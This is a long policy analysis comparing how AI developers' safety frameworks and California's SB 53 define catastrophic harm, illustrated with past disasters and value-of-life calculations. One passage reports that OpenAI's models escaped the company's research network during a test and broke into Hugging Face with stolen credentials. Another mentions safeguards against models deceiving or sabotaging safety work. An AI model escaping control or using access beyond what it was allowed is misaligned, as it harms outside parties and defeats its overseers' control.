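OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that document is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices. This explains why the definitions may differ, but not why the threshold in the Preparedness Framework is higher.

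California's SB 53 counts people who are killed or seriously injured, but OpenAI's paraphrase mentions only fatalities. An explosion that killed 20 people and badly burned 40 would meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's version of it. The difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also writes that the document covers catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53's official name). OpenAI may have used "fatalities" as shorthand, as legislative staff did with "deaths". Still, employees who build threat models from the paraphrase could overlook attacks that mostly injure people.

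In other respects, OpenAI's definition is broader than the law's. It introduces its figures with the word "including", so other harms can count too. California's law counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but OpenAI's definition also covers models that make it easier for criminals to mount large attacks themselves.

OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. The document therefore covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is unlikely to kill fifty people or destroy much property. Because of the European rules, OpenAI again covers a subject close to persuasion, which it had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release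 may work better for these risks than testing it beforehand.

### Anthropic's legal document and its proposal for new laws

Anthropic made the same separation five months before OpenAI. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement said the company would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

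Anthropic gave no death or dollar figures in the announcement. But SB 53 requires it to address catastrophic risk as California defines the term, so the legal figures apply to Anthropic whatever wording it uses in its compliance framework. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy for harms such as existential threats, so it has to use the same term for those threats and for an incident with 51 casualties.

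The two documents also cover different dangers. Anthropic announced that its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which has its own threshold in version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes all three, so for Anthropic that list may matter more than the figure of 50 people.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers, written mainly for the US federal government. The proposal defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage". A footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53, but the proposal doesn't repeat the law's figures. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it similarly wrote of "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

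Anthropic is more exact about which companies the law should cover. They would have to develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The phrase "in line with" SB 53 leaves legislators some choice about the details, including whether to keep the single-incident rule. Anthropic's proposal already differs from California's SB 53 in that it concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A nerve gas attack that killed sixty people would meet SB 53's figure but fall outside all four categories.

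The missing figure could matter more under this proposal than it does in California. One of Anthropic's options would let a government agency fine a developer, or block its next release, if the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. Without a figure, the developer might not know whether a risk of sixty deaths counted as catastrophic.

### xAI's move from 100 deaths to 50, and then to no figure

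xAI, which makes the Grok models, had its own numeric definition before either state's law took effect. In a draft framework dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or damage above $1 billion. It focused on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of leading to harm on that scale, either through weapons of mass destruction or through cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The same figures are in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on 20 August.

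The figures in xAI's draft are almost the same as those in the bills that California and New York were considering that summer. xAI published its draft four months before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and five months before the July text of SB 53, so it didn't take the figures from those texts. xAI gave no reason for its choice, but it may have seen earlier drafts of the bills, or legislators may have seen its draft.

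The definitions differed more than their figures did. xAI counted only deaths, while both bills also counted serious injuries. xAI also applied its figures only to deliberate attacks and gave no figures for loss of control.

By the time SB 53 became law, its threshold had fallen to 50 people. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced its own figures with California's definition, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes in full. This halved the number of people and added serious injuries, but xAI did not change the results its models had to achieve before release:

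| xAI framework | Size of harm | Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Dishonest answers on the MASK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 2 |
| December 2025 | SB 53's definition | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 2 |
| June 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Neither pass mark depends on how many people an attack would kill, so xAI had no obvious way to adjust them when the severity threshold fell. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the August version does very little to reduce risk.

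xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, doesn't mention California's law and takes much of its terminology from the EU's code of practice. xAI refers to its "significance and severity thresholds" without giving them. It also writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", although it doesn't set out any tiers. OpenAI had used exactly the same sentence a month earlier in a document that does have tiers. xAI may have copied it, or both companies may have worked from a common template.

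California's definition still applies to xAI after the company removed the figures, because it covers large developers whether or not they repeat it. But readers of the current framework can no longer tell how large a harm xAI means.

### One framework for several laws

Microsoft updated its existing framework in February 2026 instead of writing a separate legal document, and it did not adopt the legal figures for harm. It cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code in the change log. Microsoft now runs its first round of tests on any model these laws cover, and it has added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks.

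California's threshold could matter for some models that Microsoft rates as medium risk. A model gets this rating if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert developing a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft can release such a model under its ordinary rules, without the further review that a high rating requires, but an expert with a known weapon could plausibly kill more than 50 people. Microsoft says it considers the severity and likelihood of each scenario, but it doesn't publish the scale of harm it uses.

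Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have no separate document for California either. Both revised their general frameworks in April 2026, and Google DeepMind still describes its subject as "severe risks" without giving a number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers, including these two, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though sometimes without quantitative thresholds. A company may see little reason to repeat the law's definition, but leaving it out makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether its staff looked for threats at the lower legal threshold.

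### Does the lower figure change what OpenAI tests?

OpenAI's legal threshold is roughly 40 times lower than its own for people and 200 times lower for money. If the size of harm determined which abilities count as dangerous, the Frontier Governance Framework should have lower capability thresholds than the Preparedness Framework. For biology and cyberattacks, the thresholds are nearly identical:

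| Field | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower threshold | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tier 2: same |
| Biological and chemical weapons, upper threshold | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help | Tier 3: same |
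| Cyberattacks, lower threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Tier 2: same, with the added condition of substantial help to small organizations |
| Cyberattacks, upper threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Tier 3: same |

In both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its newer document, the thresholds describe things an AI system might do that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm". Severe harm means thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework, but in the newer document it includes an incident with 51 deaths.

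The newer document adds a Tier 1, but it doesn't seem to be an early warning for smaller attacks. For weapons, Tier 1 describes a model that offers little more than a search engine or gives experts minor help. The tiers for loss of control are also mostly new, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

OpenAI may have kept the thresholds because it can use the same tests for both levels of severity. Its biological tests measure how much a model helps someone with limited training, not how many people that person would kill. A novice who releases a known pathogen might kill sixty people or six thousand, depending on the agent, the place and luck, and no test of laboratory troubleshooting could distinguish those outcomes. OpenAI's announcement supports this explanation, since it says the new document "applies relevant parts" of the existing approach to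 legal duties.

The laws' design also made existing tests easy to reuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI rules, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter ones failed.

Reusing the tests makes little difference for OpenAI's most capable models, because ChatGPT agent and its successors have already triggered the safeguards for High biological risk. A lower threshold would matter more for a weaker model. A small, cheap model might not be able to guide a novice through growing a pathogen but still give useful help with a crude poison that could kill sixty people in a crowded station.

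The other possibility is that OpenAI added the legal figure without analyzing which new threats it would cover. The best evidence for this is radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They are unlikely to kill thousands of people, so giving them low priority under the Preparedness Framework is reasonable. The case for testing is much stronger at the legal threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, because contamination could make part of a city unusable.

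Yet OpenAI has no tier for radiological weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework and still plans only further research. Its reasons are that information about nuclear weapons is classified and that fissile material, the fuel for a nuclear explosion, is hard to obtain. Neither reason applies to a device that scatters radioactive material. OpenAI also gives no example of an attack with around sixty victims, and it doesn't say that anyone checked the old thresholds against the new figure.

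Both explanations could be partly right. The biological tests probably work for either definition, while the treatment of radiological weapons suggests that OpenAI did not reconsider every field. OpenAI may have done more analysis in private, since it says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI's unchanged pass marks don't show which explanation is right, because the same limit on how often a model answers dangerous questions could be used with any death toll in the definition.

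Later events also suggest that the lower figures have had little effect on OpenAI's major decisions. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, without needing the legal definition. Tier 3 of the legal document has the same wording as the Critical threshold, so Astra must meet Tier 3 too.

The lower figures made no difference in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 either. During a test, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of the company's research network and then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, according to KQED. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, which is on California's list of conduct, but the harm was far too small to count as catastrophic. The incident also fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which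 cites Politico, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Which document can the state enforce?

According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under this law. Anthropic names the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state can therefore most clearly hold the two companies to the frameworks they name under SB 53.

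The distinction was less clear before OpenAI published its legal document. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity. The group said the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

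OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The dispute was about a promised safeguard, so the legal figure of 50 people was not relevant to it.

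A similar complaint would be harder to make under the Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI doesn't attach particular safeguards to any tier in that legal document. It promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which it doesn't quantify. In the voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists specific safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity, and at the Critical level it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore makes firmer promises there, even though the Frontier Governance Framework is enforceable and has the lower severity threshold.

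The Preparedness Framework may still have some legal force. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on releases. A lawyer could argue that this makes parts of the Preparedness Framework binding. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation of OpenAI. No court appears to have ruled on how far the law binds a company to its voluntary promises.

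## Which past disasters would count under each definition?

COVID-19 was large enough to meet OpenAI's, California's and Anthropic's definitions of severe or catastrophic harm. Of seven other well-known attacks and failures, only the September 11 attacks clearly meet more than one of these definitions. Four were large computer incidents, and none of those four caused damage close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.

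AI caused none of these events. The table below shows only whether harm of the same size would qualify, so it leaves out SB 53's list of dangerous conduct and OpenAI's "net new" criterion. OpenAI's "thousands" is treated as at least 2,000 people, and "hundreds of billions" as at least $200 billion. Losses are not adjusted for inflation.

| Event | Deaths | Injuries | Losses | OpenAI, 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic, version 3 |
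|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 14 | 54 critical or severe; about 5,500 people went to hospital | No standard estimate | No | Probably | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 others infected | About $320 million for cleanup; over $1 billion in total | No | Probably not | No |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 | More than 6,000, many of them minor | Tens of billions of dollars, including at least $10 billion in property | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
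| WannaCry, 2017 | None confirmed | None confirmed | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | No | Unclear | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | None confirmed | About $10 billion | No | Probably | No |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | None confirmed | None confirmed | At least $5.4 billion | No | Probably not | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | None | None | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | No | Probably not | No |
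| COVID-19 | About 7 million reported; roughly 15 million excess deaths in 2020–21 | Millions in hospital | More than $10 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The death counts are fairly reliable, except for COVID-19, but the loss figures are rough. The NotPetya figure comes from a White House assessment, and the Jaguar Land Rover figure comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades cyber incidents. For CrowdStrike, Allianz Commercial (2026) cites an estimate by Parametrix, a company that models the cost of outages. That estimate covers only Fortune 500 companies, so the worldwide loss was larger.

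September 11 qualifies under OpenAI's definition because of the number of people killed and injured. Its financial losses would not have been enough. To qualify on financial losses alone, a disaster would have to be about as expensive as Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm in US history. Katrina did about $125 billion in damage in 2005, or around $200 billion at today's prices.

Many security writers call NotPetya the costliest cyberattack in history, but it would have needed to be about twenty times as costly to count under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's case for tracking cyberattacks therefore has to rest on possible future attacks rather than past ones. Allianz Commercial cites one such scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which a major cyberattack exposes the world economy to $3.5 trillion in losses.

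September 11 would meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths in a single incident even if a court treated each of the four plane crashes as a separate incident. The two crashes at the World Trade Center and the one at the Pentagon each killed more than 50 people. The crash of Flight 93 in Pennsylvania, which killed 40 passengers and crew, would be below the threshold.

The Anthropic column is the hardest to fill in. Anthropic gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk. COVID-19 fits, and the company uses it as a benchmark for novel weapons. The September 11 attacks closed the New York Stock Exchange for several days, grounded all civilian flights in the United States and led to two long wars. Trade, finance and government kept working in most of the world, so the attacks arguably fall short of Anthropic's examples.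 But they were clearly a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word, so whether they count depends on whether the "plain meaning" or the examples take priority.

### The sarin attack and the meaning of "serious injury"

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of liquid sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. Hospitals saw about 5,510 patients. Doctors judged 17 of them critically ill, 37 severely ill and 984 moderately ill, with the moderate cases mostly involving vision problems. Most of the rest had mild symptoms or came only because they feared exposure.

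The result under each definition depends on which patients count:

| Who counts as seriously or gravely injured | Injured | Injured plus deaths, at most | More than 50 people (SB 53)? | Thousands (OpenAI)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical patients only | 17 | 31 | No | No |
| Critical and severe patients | 54 | 68 | Yes | No |
| Moderately ill patients too | 1,038 | 1,052 | Yes | Probably not |
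| Everyone who went to hospital | 5,510 | 5,524 | Yes | Yes |

The totals are upper limits because some of the critical patients later died, which puts them in both groups.

The second row uses the most natural reading of "serious injury". On that reading, the attack passes California's threshold by between 4 and 18 people, so it might have fallen short if doctors had graded a few patients differently.

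A California court would probably not rely on the doctors' labels alone. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", but other California laws offer models. For workplace accidents, the state treats an injury as serious if the worker has to stay in hospital for treatment rather than just observation. One Tokyo hospital, St. Luke's, admitted more than 100 victims that day, although it kept some of them mainly for observation. California's criminal law includes loss of consciousness in its definition of serious bodily injury. Either approach could take the total well past 50, so the attack would probably count under SB 53.

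OpenAI's phrase "grave injury" seems stricter, since several days of dim vision and headaches would not usually count as grave. Even with all 984 moderately ill patients included, the total is just over 1,000, which few people would call "thousands". The attack meets OpenAI's definition only if everyone who went to a hospital counts as gravely injured, which would be hard to defend.

Although the real attack's toll didn't reach the thousands, OpenAI might still take a plan for a similar attack seriously. The table shows what happened, whereas companies apply their definitions in advance, to what an attack could plausibly do. Aum's sarin was impure, and its members let it evaporate from bags on the floor instead of spraying it. A purer agent and a better method could have killed many more people on the same trains, so the toll in a threat model based on a well-executed subway attack might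 reach the thousands.

The difference between actual and potential harm is even larger for anthrax. The anthrax letters of 2001 contained a few grams of spores and killed five people. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms, released from a plane over Washington on a calm night, could kill between one and three million. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers those with "the potential to cause" consequences like those of COVID-19, so such a weapon would still count even if it were used only in a small attack.

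The anthrax letters also show how SB 53's separate thresholds can leave out an attack that most people remember as a national emergency. The letters made 22 people ill, fewer than half the number required. An FBI document put the total damage above $1 billion, but researchers later estimated the cost of decontaminating buildings, the part easiest to call property damage, at about $320 million. The sender also posted the letters in two batches, about three weeks apart, so a court might treat them as two incidents.

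### NotPetya and the meaning of "property"

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious software in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The software spread by itself between computers and scrambled their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no real way to recover their files. Within hours it had reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business.

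Under OpenAI's definition the calculation is short. The full $10 billion counts, and that is 5% of $200 billion.

SB 53 has a much lower figure but counts fewer kinds of loss. The attack probably meets the single-incident rule because all the damage came from one release. It is less clear how much of the $10 billion was "damage to, or loss of, property", the wording that California State Assembly staff recorded in September 2025. Property damage would have to make up more than 10% of the total to reach the threshold.

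Maersk's losses give a rough idea of what share of the damage was to property. Its chairman said the company had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the company estimated its loss at up to $300 million. If restoring each machine cost $1,500 including technicians' time, a made-up but plausible figure, the total would be about $74 million, or a quarter of the loss. The rest would be mostly lost shipping business and the cost of working by hand. If the same share applied to every victim, NotPetya would have done $2.5 billion in property damage and would easily qualify.

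This calculation treats the cost of restoring a computer's data as property damage. That is reasonable because courts often measure damage to a car or a house by the cost of repair, and SB 53 covers intangible property. But most of the machines survived, so if only hardware that victims had to throw away counted, NotPetya's total might fall far below $1 billion.

Merck's insurance dispute offers some support for the broader reading because it shows that businesses treat ruined data as a form of property damage. The company claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which covered the destruction or corruption of data and software. New Jersey courts rejected the insurers' argument that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties later settled. The dispute doesn't determine what SB 53 means, since an insurance policy is a contract that can also cover lost income.

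The bill's July 2025 wording, which California State Assembly staff gave as "rights in money or property", might have made the question easier to answer. A payment that a customer already owed Maersk under a contract is a right to money, so losing it might have counted. A sale that Maersk only hoped to make probably would not have counted under either version.

The CrowdStrike outage was more than half as expensive as NotPetya but probably did very little property damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. But the computers' data remained intact, and technicians could usually fix a machine by deleting one file. Most of the $5.4 billion cost came from people and equipment standing idle.

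The attack on Jaguar Land Rover raises the same problem. It stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks in 2025 and affected more than 5,000 other organizations, including suppliers and dealers. The loss consisted largely of cars that were never built, which are not lost property in the way that cars burned in a warehouse would be.

WannaCry, which struck a month before NotPetya, is harder to judge. It encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a large part of England's health service, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. If the highest loss estimate of $4 billion is right, at least a quarter of that, $1 billion, would have to be property damage for the attack to qualify. If the total was only a few hundred million dollars, it would not qualify even if all of the loss counted as property damage.

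For these four incidents, the kind of loss counted matters more than whether the threshold is $1 billion or, say, $2 billion. If SB 53 counted all economic damage, NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover would all exceed its threshold. OpenAI counts all economic damage, but none of the four incidents reaches its much higher threshold.

### How governments grade disasters

Governments were grading disasters by size long before AI developers were. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) assesses 89 risks, from rail accidents to pandemics. For each risk, it describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones, and scores its impact from 1 to 5. The table shows the register's example figures and where the AI developers' definitions would fall, at an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound.

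| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost | Comparable AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Up to 8 | Up to 18 | Millions of pounds | None |
| 2, limited | Up to 40 | Up to 80 | Tens of millions | SB 53, if 51 people are injured |
| 3, moderate | Up to 200 | Up to 400 | Hundreds of millions | SB 53, if 51 people die or property losses just pass $1 billion |
| 4, significant | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 | Billions | None |
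| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions | OpenAI |

California therefore uses the word "catastrophic" for harm that British planners would call moderate or even limited. The injury counts are not exactly comparable, because the register's casualties include illness and effects on mental health, while California counts only serious injuries.

OpenAI's threshold of 2,000 deaths or grave injuries is only about twice the number of deaths at which level 5, the register's top level, begins. Its $200 billion threshold is about fifteen times the economic cost at which level 5 begins, which is around £10 billion, or $13 billion. The register counts lost working hours as an economic cost, so the gap doesn't arise because the register defines economic damage more narrowly.

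One argument for a higher financial threshold at OpenAI is that its models could cause harm anywhere, while the register mainly concerns harm within the UK, which has about 69 million people. A loss of £10 billion hurts one country more than it hurts the whole world. The same argument applies to deaths, but the number of people in OpenAI's threshold is only slightly above the British one.

California's dollar figure also looks low compared with the damage from ordinary disasters. The United States had 27 disasters in 2024 that each did more than $1 billion in economic damage, up from 14 in 2018, according to GAO, the federal government's audit office. Most were storms, which destroy a lot of property, so many would probably have met SB 53's figure if an AI model had caused them.

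British planners can also give a high score to an event that kills few people, because they consider seven kinds of impact, including effects on essential services, public behaviour, security and the environment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that planners raised the failure of water supplies to the catastrophic level after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had expected. Anthropic's phrase about destabilizing global systems has a similar purpose, but the company doesn't divide the harm into types or levels.

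The guide also adds a new risk called "digital resilience failure", based partly on the CrowdStrike outage. Officials say the impact of such a failure could range from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The CrowdStrike outage wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition and probably wouldn't meet California's, but it was serious enough for the government to start planning for a worse one.

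The sarin attack belongs at level 2 by its 14 deaths, but could reach level 5 for casualties because 5,500 people went to hospital. The 2025 register has separate entries for smaller, medium and larger chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which officials rate limited, moderate and catastrophic respectively. They can therefore plan for a gas attack with thirty victims without treating it like a pandemic.

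### How many dollars equal one casualty?

Dividing the dollar figure in each numeric definition by the number of people gives a rough number of dollars per person, which can be used to compare the definitions. No developer is known to have derived its figures this way.

| Scale | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
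| UK register, level 5 | 1,000 deaths | £10 billion | £10 million (about $13 million) |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, lowest reading | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million |

US agencies make a similar comparison when they use the "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

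The online table in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

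California's $20 million is near the top of that range. Fifty deaths valued at $14.1 million each would total about $705 million, not far from $1 billion. The match is much worse for injuries. The transportation department has valued a serious injury at roughly a tenth of a death, so 50 serious injuries would total about $75 million.

OpenAI's $100 million per death is seven times the health department's central value of $14.1 million and almost five times its highest. To make its two thresholds match at the central value, OpenAI would have to lower the dollar figure from $200 billion to about $28 billion, which would still exclude NotPetya, or raise the number of deaths from 2,000 to about 14,000.

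One could defend a high ratio by arguing that economic damage often overstates what society loses. If Jaguar Land Rover can't deliver a car, the customer may buy one from a competitor, whose gain partly offsets the loss. Stolen money still exists, too. Nothing offsets a death in this way. But to explain OpenAI's figures with this argument, one would have to assume that only about one dollar in seven of the damage was a real loss.

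The official values are controversial. In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the monetary value of saved lives when it sets new clean-air rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its earlier estimates of the benefits of cutting two pollutants were too uncertain. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life, partly because the guidance could appear to inflate the benefits of regulation. It returned to a method consistent with that of other agencies. Economists also base these values on small risks spread over many people, so the values may be a poor guide to a single event that kills thousands. People could reasonably fear such an event more than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

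OpenAI's ratio is also much less certain than California's because both of its figures are vague plurals. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 to nearly 10,000, and "hundreds of billions" could mean $200 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The ratio falls to $20 million, the same as California's, with 10,000 people and $200 billion, and rises to $500 million with 2,000 people and $1 trillion. The lowest reading of both figures is the most natural for a threshold, but the definition also allows the other readings, and the ratio varies 25-fold across them.

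## Which harms fall below the thresholds, and what covers them?

No harm publicly traced to a frontier AI model appears to have reached OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, or California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Other rules have to cover the smaller harms that AI already causes, and which rules apply depends partly on why a harm falls below the thresholds.

| Harm | Why it falls below | Main protection instead |
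|---|---|---|
| A poisoning that kills 12 people | Too few victims | Criminal law, and safeguards that developers built against larger attacks |
| Online fraud against millions of people | The losses come from separate crimes | Fraud law, banks' own checks, usage policies |
| Deaths linked to chatbot conversations | Each death is a separate event | Product liability, chatbot laws, rules for model behavior |
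| Election manipulation | The damage isn't deaths, injuries or lost property | Election law, usage policies, EU rules |
| A bloodless seizure of power | The damage isn't deaths, injuries or lost property | Constitutional and competition law, and in part Anthropic's policy |

### Small and scattered harms

If someone used a chatbot's advice to kill twelve people with poison, the police would treat it as mass murder, but it would be too small for any of the numeric definitions. Twenty such attacks a year would kill 240 people annually, and the total would pass 2,000 in the ninth year. OpenAI's figures don't require the deaths to come from a single incident, but governments would have had eight years to respond by then, so the harm probably wouldn't count as immediate or beyond remedy.

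Americans reported about $16.6 billion in losses from fraud and other internet crime to the FBI in 2024, though much of that may have had nothing to do with AI. That total is more than sixteen times California's dollar threshold and about a twelfth of OpenAI's on its lowest reading. But the losses came from hundreds of thousands of separate crimes, so California's single-incident rule excludes nearly all of them.

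Deaths linked to chatbots are scattered in the same way. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since people in distress often turn to whatever is available, and a good reply may help. But if bad replies contributed to the deaths of one in 20,000 of these people, 60 would die. That is more than California's threshold of 50, but each death would count as a separate incident under the law. The law's list of dangerous conduct also doesn't include bad advice to a person in distress.

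### Harms that are hard to count

An AI campaign could decide a close election by changing a few thousand votes. If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes and the campaign persuaded 6,000 of the opponent's supporters to switch to that candidate, the candidate would have lost without it, because each switch changes the margin by two. However, nobody can observe how those 6,000 people would otherwise have voted, and there is no accepted dollar value for the harm of electing the wrong government.

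Concentrated power is just as hard to quantify. Anthropic's policy covers automated research that rapidly disrupts the global balance of power, but a small group could gradually take control of one country without disturbing that balance much. Courts, constitutions and competition authorities are the usual protection, but they work less well once the group controls them.

Some manipulation causes deaths that are visible only in statistics. Suppose a pandemic kills 2% of unvaccinated older people and 0.2% of vaccinated ones. An AI campaign that talked 200,000 older people out of vaccination would cause about 3,600 extra deaths. Epidemiologists could estimate the total, but they couldn't say which of the dead would have lived if vaccinated, and some of the 200,000 might have refused the vaccine anyway.

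On these invented figures, the campaign would cross OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. OpenAI's thresholds alone don't rule out persuasion, so its decision to drop the subject is harder to explain.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated persuasion on four levels, up to Critical for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It promised not to release a model rated above Medium after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o on the border of Medium for persuasion in 2024, and o1 as Medium later that year, so the category didn't block either release.

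Version 2 removed persuasion in April 2025. Besides saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, OpenAI argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle them in several other ways:

- The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.
- Its usage rules ban political campaigning and lobbying.
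- Staff investigate misuse, including influence operations, where a government or other group secretly tries to shape public opinion.
- The company works with C2PA, a group that develops ways to label where images and other media come from, and supports state bills on the same subject.

OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. But it didn't put persuasion on its lesser list of Research Categories, a middle option it used for nuclear weapons.

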